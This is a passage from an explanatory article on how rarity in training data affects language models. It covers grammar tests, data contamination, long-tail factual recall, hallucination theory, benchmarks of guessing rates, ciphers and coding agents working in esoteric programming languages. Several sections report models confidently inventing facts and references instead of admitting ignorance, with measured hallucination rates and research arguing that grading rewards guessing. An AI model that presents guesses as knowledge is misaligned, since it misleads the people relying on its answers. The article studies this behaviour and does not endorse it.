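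Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On patterns where the models did worse with rarer words, people did worse too. Among the pairs they could decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. The models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the same pairs, and by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence. Unclear pairs therefore seem to explain part of the models' decline but not all of it.

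### The scoring method can change the trend

*FreqBLiMP* also shows how much a model's score depends on the scoring method. A researcher can add up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and count the model as right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Or the researcher can ask the model whether each sentence is grammatically acceptable, and count the model as right if "Yes" is more probable for the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50% with either method.

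One of the patterns, "drop argument", depends on which verbs can go without an object. "Anna is eating" is fine, for example, but "Anna is devouring" is not. These are the average scores of six base models on it:

| Scoring method | Common words | Very rare words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 66.6% | 65.0% | −1.6 points |
| Yes/no question | 87.0% | 72.6% | −14.4 points |

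The flat trend in the sentence-probability scores is poor evidence that the models handle rare words well. Even with common words, that method scores about 20 points lower, so it was already failing to measure much of what the models could do, and its scores had less room to fall.

The yes/no question isn't always the better method, since it put one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, close to chance even with common words. On one pattern of subject–verb agreement, the score fell from 91.1% to 87.4% by sentence probability but rose slightly by yes/no question. The choice of method matters even more after post-training. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B averaged 58.9% by sentence probability and 88.3% by yes/no question. A fair test uses more than one scoring method and first checks that each works on common material.

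Low probability also does not necessarily mean low quality. Rarer words made sentences much less probable in every base model, but the models' accuracy across all 67 patterns, measured by sentence probability, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points.

### Leaked questions and causes

A model may score well because its training data contained the test. Xu and colleagues check for this by splitting each question into overlapping 50-character stretches and searching the dataset for each one. They call a question "clean" if fewer than 20% of its stretches appear there and "dirty" if at least 80% do.

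This method misses rewordings, which are common. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one reworded copy in Olmo 3's data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the copies. Deleting the affected questions from the test may not be enough. When the researchers trained models on reworded questions from one reasoning benchmark, at about the rate copies occur naturally, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on its other questions.

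Test questions that leak into the training data can exaggerate the effect of rarity, because tests on popular subjects have more copies online. Leaks can also hide the effect if the few texts on a rare subject include the test. The safest control is to write new questions after the developer has collected the training data. For factual questions, a text that states the fact is not a leak, because the scarcity prediction is about how many such texts there are.

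Even with these controls, a correlation between rarity and error doesn't show that more texts would help. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the documents on a subject, as Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues did for factual questions in 2023. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often use small models or train an existing model further on added documents. Spiesberger and colleagues added documents this way. As a check, they also trained on texts that resembled the test questions but weren't copies, and the scores barely changed. Still, documents added at the end of training may have a stronger effect than the same documents scattered among trillions of tokens.

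### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a model solves 12 of 80 problems in a rare programming language, or 15%. If the 80 are a random sample of such problems, the Wilson formula gives a range for the model's true success rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of problems, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 80, the range is about 9% to 24%. If the model solved none of the 80, its true rate could still be almost 5%.

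Suppose another model solves 20 of 80 different problems, or 25%. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the models were equally good. With 80 problems per model, a test can reliably detect only large declines. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 15% and 34%, but would need about 900 problems per model to detect a difference between 15% and 20% as reliably.

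Testing both models on the same problems can help a great deal, because only the problems on which their results differ count. If the second model solves the same 12 problems as the first and eight more, the chance of such a one-sided result between equally good models is below 1%. The same applies to testing one model on two versions of each problem.

Testing more problems per subject doesn't make up for testing few subjects. Five rare languages with 80 problems each give 400 results, but the weak scarcity prediction is about a tendency across subjects, so there are only five subjects to compare.

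## Facts that the training data rarely states

The scarcity prediction is most likely to hold for factual questions. A model can learn a grammar rule from millions of texts that follow it, but it can't work out a minor poet's birth year from texts about other poets. Unless it learned the year from some document, it has to guess. Facts are also convenient for testing because answers are easy to grade and researchers can ask about thousands of subjects.

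### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer to each question in two standard question sets. They used a program to record which people, places and things each document mentions, across 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

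Counting the documents that name both a question's subject and its answer is a rough method. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Simpler counts did worse. Among questions with fewer than five documents naming both, accuracy was unrelated to the number of documents naming only the subject or only the answer.

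"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" reports that the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the largest open model tested, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents in the training data to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. To find out whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters each. The first trained on a large set of web pages, and the second on the same set without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains a little of the drop.

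Confusing questions do not explain the models' lower accuracy on rare facts. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, while the models tended to do worse as documents became scarcer. Because these people had the answer in front of them, the comparison does not show that people would remember rare facts any better than the models.

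Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. They expected little from larger datasets, because a moderate increase, such as fivefold, usually improves accuracy only slightly. They also expected little from more varied data, because the five datasets they compared covered much the same facts in similar proportions.

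Nobody has built a model of that size. The forecast assumed that only model size would change, but training datasets have also grown. The largest models of BLOOM's generation trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while most of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion. Current models can also reason before they answer. Later measurements suggest that far smaller models store most rare facts, at least those that appear on Wikipedia.

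### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues measured the effects of model size and topic rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

The service SourceVerify searched for each of the 8,913 references the models produced and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with what it found. Matching details raised a reference's score, conflicting details lowered it, and details it could not check counted as zero. A language model then judged whether the reference suited the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four ran the comparison with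 human reviewers. The service's ratings matched 94.4% of the human ratings, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the 16 models that have a known size and use all their parameters for every prediction:

quality = σ(1.48 × log P + 0.46 × log S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and the logarithms are to base 10. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

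For a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic "climate change", which has 1,222,665 works, the part in brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 = 0.34, which the curve converts to a quality of 0.58. For the same model and the topic with 32 works, the part in brackets is −1.77 and the quality is 0.15.

| | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, formula | 0.58 | 0.15 |
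| 1.6 trillion parameters, formula | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), measured | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The formula also implies that a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. That reduction in works lowers the sum by 0.46, and doubling the number of parameters raises it by 0.45. To reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters according to the published coefficients, though Smith and colleagues put the figure at about 50 trillion. Both figures are well outside the range of the data.

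The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 0.61 and 0.45. In the strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, frequency had almost no effect over most of the range. Its quality had a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of works, although it did poorly on the rarest topic.

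Smith and colleagues could not search any model's training data, and the number of works in OpenAlex is a weak proxy for frequency in that data. The number also mixes how often texts repeat a fact with how many facts there are. Suppose a model has memorized 1% of the papers on every topic. That would be about 12,000 papers on climate change, from which it could list the ten it memorized best, but probably none of the 32 on rural school dropout. Its quality would fall on small topics even if it memorized rare papers just as well as common ones.

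A second measurement avoids this problem. Among the correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but only 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models do seem to produce correct references to less prominent papers. But all this evidence concerns English-language references requested with one prompt, and nobody has tested the formula on other kinds of fact.

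The mistakes of the smallest models show what models produce in place of facts they haven't learned. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters named an author called Smith on all 24 topics. This is the bias McCoy and colleagues described, in which models favor common wordings when the input does little to determine the answer.

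### Interference from common material

Smith and colleagues suggest that rare facts are harder to recall because a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the representations overlap. Recalling one fact also partly activates others, and a fact that training has reinforced only a few times may be too weak to distinguish from them. A larger network has more directions and therefore less overlap. The formula is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

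*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes a related problem in training. Each text on a rare fact adjusts the model's parameters only slightly, and the much more frequent adjustments from other texts can overwrite that change.

At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into nested groups by subject and gave each group its own block of extra parameters. Only a group's own documents could change its block. When the model received a question, it loaded the blocks for the matching subject.

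One test asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the fifth of the elements that its training data mentioned least. A model with extra blocks amounting to about 10% of its size got 83%. Both models trained on the same dataset, so a large part of the ordinary model's failure can't have been due to missing documents. The blocks come from a bank that can be many times larger than the model, so the method saves working memory rather than total storage.

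### Why a model invents an answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) offers a statistical explanation of why a model that doesn't know a fact makes one up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the explanation to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The argument concerns facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern helps to predict. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the data never gives. A model that imitates the source has to produce such statements about as often as the source does, but it can only guess the dates, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance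 of being right. About a fifth of its birthday statements are then wrong, even if every training statement was true and the model memorised them all.

The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because matching the frequencies gives the lowest loss, as in the coffee example. With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives:

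error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. If s is 0.20 and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion statements and 15.3% with ten million. With 10,000 statements the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for kinds of fact that appear so rarely.

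The theorem also doesn't show that chatbots must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions from a fixed database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. That program would invent nothing, but it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training could move a language model in the same direction.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models often guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different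 wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question, give one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores −6 points on average.

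### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a partly right answer or an admission of ignorance scores zero.

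The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but it guessed much less often, with a hallucination rate of 26%.

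In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) replaced the original test and removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
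|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, original test) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, harder test) | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, harder test) | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Excluding partly right answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's, although Fable gave more right answers overall. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

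A model's tendency to guess can also change much faster than its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lowered the guessing rate from 92% to 51% at the highest reasoning setting, with only a modest gain in accuracy. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that ignorance and guessing are separate problems, although it doesn't show that a change in grading caused the drop.

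AA-Omniscience's developers selected questions that were hard for leading models, and the benchmark does not measure how often the training data states each fact. Its results show how models respond when they lack an answer, but not how often they lack one because the fact is rare in the training data.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but didn't recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

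To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if the model got more than half of eight attempts right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, and the model had to pass all four. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

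By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro store 95% to 98% of the facts but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. Rarity makes far more difference to recall than to storage, as the results for Gemini-3-Pro show when Calderon and colleagues compare the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
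|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

In small models, storage is still the main problem. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. Such a steep improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare facts need 10^18 parameters.

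Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests but as recalled only if it passes all four. The definitions can't explain why the gap is wider for rare facts, since they apply equally to popular ones. The choice of Wikipedia is a more serious limit, because even its least visited pages are encyclopedia articles. The models may well not have stored facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a scanned report.

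One likely reason a model fails to recall a fact it has stored is that the fact appeared in too few settings during training. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small models on 100 invented facts, each a pair of symbols embedded in a sequence of other symbols. They used ten kinds of sequence and varied how many kinds each fact appeared in. All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the kinds of sequence they had trained on. But when each fact had appeared in only one or two kinds, some models could not recall it in a new kind, however long they trained. A rare fact has usually appeared in few settings as well as few documents, and both make it harder to recall.

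GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. With multiple-choice questions, most models did no worse on the reversed version, so they had learned the connection and could recognise answers they could not produce.

Sampling can also lose a stored fact. Badhe and colleagues note that rules that drop improbable tokens may drop the right answer to a rare question. For example, Olmo 3's cut-off would exclude a correct name that had a 3% probability if more common names made up the top 95% of the total probability.

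### Reasoning before answering

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This is surprising because a question about where a band first played has no steps to work through.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They first replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. The extra tokens seem to let the network do more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. But filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

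The content of the reasoning helped more. Before answering, the model tends to list related facts, much as a person might recall a band's other concerts while trying to remember the first. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a new prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement from reasoning, measured by the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts was right. The model had produced context that helped it recall the answer, without any new information from outside.

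However, the model can also invent these related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each one, and found that reasoning that included false facts was much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Selecting attempts whose related facts were all true improved accuracy.

Reasoning also doesn't help with every kind of rare fact. Smith and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with and without it. With reasoning, the quality of the references the models wrote rose from 0.05 to 0.11 in the smallest, but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 in the middle one and from 0.29 to 0.21 in the largest. Gekhman and colleagues, however, found large gains from reasoning in a Qwen3 model of the same size as the largest. Reasoning may leave more room for invention in references because each one requires several exact details. The models also used different sampling settings when they reasoned,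 which may have affected the scores.

### Looking the fact up

Retrieval puts the fact into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it. This clearly helps on factual questions, though Bender did not expect it to. Kandpal and colleagues gave models of up to 20 billion parameters the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and the models did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones, as people had.

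A real system has to find the relevant paragraph before the model can use it. Kandpal and colleagues tried a standard search method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question, and added the top three to the prompt. The models did better on facts of every frequency, and rare facts improved so much that the models no longer did worse on them. The search found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts.

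In the *NanoKnow* experiment, however, some advantage for common answers remained even with the document in the prompt. The two results differ on how hard rare questions are once the model has the document, but in both, having it removes most of the disadvantage.

But retrieval only works if somebody has published the fact where the search can reach it and the model runs a search. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that misjudge their own knowledge will run unnecessary searches and skip necessary ones. A model that readily guesses, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on their test, may need an instruction to search every time.

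The model also needs a suitable search term. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms, which a model may have to recognise before it can write a useful query. Diagnosis can be harder still, because the obvious search term, the name of the disease, is also the answer being sought. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patients' symptoms.

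## Unusual tasks that can be worked out step by step

Many unusual tasks are rare as a whole but made up of common steps. Anyone who knows the alphabet, for example, can decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher once they know the rule. The case for predicting poor output from scarce training material is therefore weaker for these tasks than for facts such as a minor poet's birth year, which nobody can work out. Researchers have tested how much the familiar steps help language models with ciphers, obscure programming languages and invented human-like languages.

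### Likely and unlikely answers

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues argued that a system keeps traces of the problem that shaped it. The human spine, for instance, evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which is one reason people get back pain. Next-word prediction over Internet text shaped language models, so the researchers expected to find traces of it in how models perform quite different tasks. They predicted that, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text, and sometimes when the input is likely text.

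One of the eleven tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode a shift of 12, you count back 12 places, so "I" becomes "W". A shift of 13 works the same way but is over 100 times more common on the Internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is in good English and has the right number of words and the right first letter.

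GPT-4 showed all three effects:

| Task | What varied | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | How likely the answer is as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the answer is as text | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | How likely the input is as text | 21% | 11% |

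Arithmetic gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models made mistakes, because tasks the models always got right couldn't show an effect. The percentages therefore don't describe everyday use.

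Bayes' rule shows how a preference for likely text can spoil an exact task. Suppose the evidence a model gets from the cipher favors the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 1,000 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 10,000 times more common as text. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for the ordinary sentence, so the model is right only about 9% of the time. If the model first writes out the letters one by one, and this raises the evidence for the correct sentence to a million to one, it is right about 99% of the time, even though its preference for common text hasn't changed.

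### The same tests on a reasoning model

This calculation suggests that models which reason before answering should do much better on rare tasks but keep some of the bias. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, when they repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on likely ones.

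The gap between common and rare versions of a task nearly disappeared with o1. It had similar scores within each of five pairs, such as forming an acronym from the first letter of each word or from the second. But many of the scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse on 12 than on 13 when the sentence was less likely.

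OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. For acronyms, o1 was 100% accurate on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare version. The same was true of ciphers, while the other three pairs showed almost no difference. On some tasks, then, rarity made o1 use more tokens without making it much less accurate. A user who sees only the final answer would notice this only through a longer wait or a higher bill, if at all.

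Reasoning doesn't remove the bias entirely because a model writes its reasoning by the same kind of prediction. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The answer is the meaningless "rakibo zlmqwe", but after reasoning that was correct according to the paper, the model wrote "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first string into an English word. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o decoded at best 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right.

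Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2023 tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *CipherBank* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1 and other models on several ciphers and found frequent errors in names. These errors fit the pattern, since names are hard to predict from the surrounding words. But *CipherBank* did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so the size of the effect in current models is still unknown.

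### Eighty problems in five rare languages

Programming languages allow a stricter test, because a computer can check the result. Sharma and Chopra first published EsoLang-Bench in March 2026. Its 80 problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

The five rare languages are all "esoteric" ones, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. Each can in principle express any computation that Python can. The table gives the number of public code repositories tagged with each language and the best score that any of five models reached with any style of prompt:

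| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary general-purpose code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change numbers in a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves around a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
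| Shakespeare | The code reads like the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every prompt contained documentation for the language. No model solved a single problem above the easiest of the four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which is well within what chance would produce. Trying each problem eight times helped little. The best result, 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98, came from GPT-5.4 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output and error messages. (An interpreter is the program that runs the code.)

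Worked examples can help more when a rare language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports that examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth, which is closely related to Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

The mistakes differed by language. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs usually had valid syntax but often computed the wrong thing, while its Whitespace programs almost never ran. Even when the prompt told models to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they added visible text such as an introductory sentence or the markers that usually surround code. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to scarcity, arguing that models fail at syntax in the rarest languages and at logic in the less rare ones. Their counts don't quite support this, because Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, where most programs were valid.

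On the project's web page in March, Sharma and Chopra wrote that the results exposed how code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning", a conclusion close to the stochastic-parrot description. Agents that could run code did somewhat better, but the highest score on Brainfuck was only 13.8%.

### Programs that write the programs

Three months later, two of the same researchers and a colleague published *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which reported very different results on the same problems. They tested six agents on four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could keep files from one problem to the next, test its programs any number of times, and submit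 up to three answers per problem. The prompt contained a reference card for the language but no solved problems from the test.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
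| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

("Xhigh" is a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The study's list of settings gives "kimi-k2-thinking" as the identifier for Kimi K2.5, so that row may describe an older Kimi model.)

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that produced code in the rare language, Brainfuck or Befunge-98, instead of writing it themselves. The prompt did not suggest this technique, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

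Brainfuck shows why this helps. Instead of variables, the language has a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to the current cell. To add the second cell to the first, a programmer writes `>[-<+>]<`. The first symbol moves the pointer right. The code in brackets subtracts one from the second cell, moves left, adds one to the first cell, and moves right again, repeating until the second cell reaches zero. The last symbol returns the pointer to the first cell.

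Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder. The digit "5" arrives as its character code, 53, and a result such as 315 doesn't fit in a cell. The program has to read each number digit by digit, store the digits in separate cells, carry from one column to the next, handle minus signs and convert the result back into characters. A single extra pointer movement can ruin the output.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the first three Brainfuck problems by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and the agent's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. The agent then wrote a small Python library that gave the cells fixed positions, kept track of the pointer, and produced the symbols for each operation. If the pointer was on cell 3 and the next step needed cell 10, the library wrote seven ">" symbols. Further functions used these operations to copy numbers, compare them and do decimal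 arithmetic. The library produced a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests, and the agent reused the library for later problems.

This is roughly what a compiler does when it turns readable code into instructions for a processor. The generators did not have to be written in Python. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems with Python generators, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 with each language.

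Sharma and colleagues then made both agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. To enforce the rule, the researchers also took away the agents' general access to the command line, so some of the drop may come from losing other uses of it, such as scripts for checking results. Combining the two studies gives a rough picture of what each kind of help was worth to GPT-5.4:

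| GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no interpreter | 2 |
| Up to five revisions with the interpreter's feedback | 5 |
| Agent with unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent free to write a generator | 79 |

It is less clear how the ban affected the other languages. Sharma and colleagues state in their online summary that it barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents could already solve problems without a generator. But the paper describes Opus 4.6 building a generator for Whitespace before it attempted the first problem, and notes that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt Whitespace code. A script would also avoid the trouble in the March tests, since it can write the invisible characters without adding an introduction.

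### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Weaker agents might simply not have thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based on what Opus 4.6 had done, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate digits, and fix errors in the generator instead of patching the Brainfuck. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working helper code, but no solved problems.

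| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice made almost no difference, but the library brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck. These agents could use the library but could not reliably build one themselves, and Haiku 4.5 could not use it at all. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved steadily with more runs, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom.

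One model's results on a rare task are therefore weak evidence of how another model will do. The six agents scored within seven points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test based on real Python projects, but they were 88 points apart on the four rare languages. A model that scores close to the best on common work may be far worse on unusual work.

### Whether the scarcity prediction survives

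The strong form of the scarcity prediction, that output cannot be good where examples are few, is false for these languages. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Shakespeare, the rarest of the five. The models are unlikely to have trained on leaked solutions, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by early March 2026, about when the problems became public. The researchers can't rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on other programs in these languages, but it would have had little reason to do so for a language with no commercial use.

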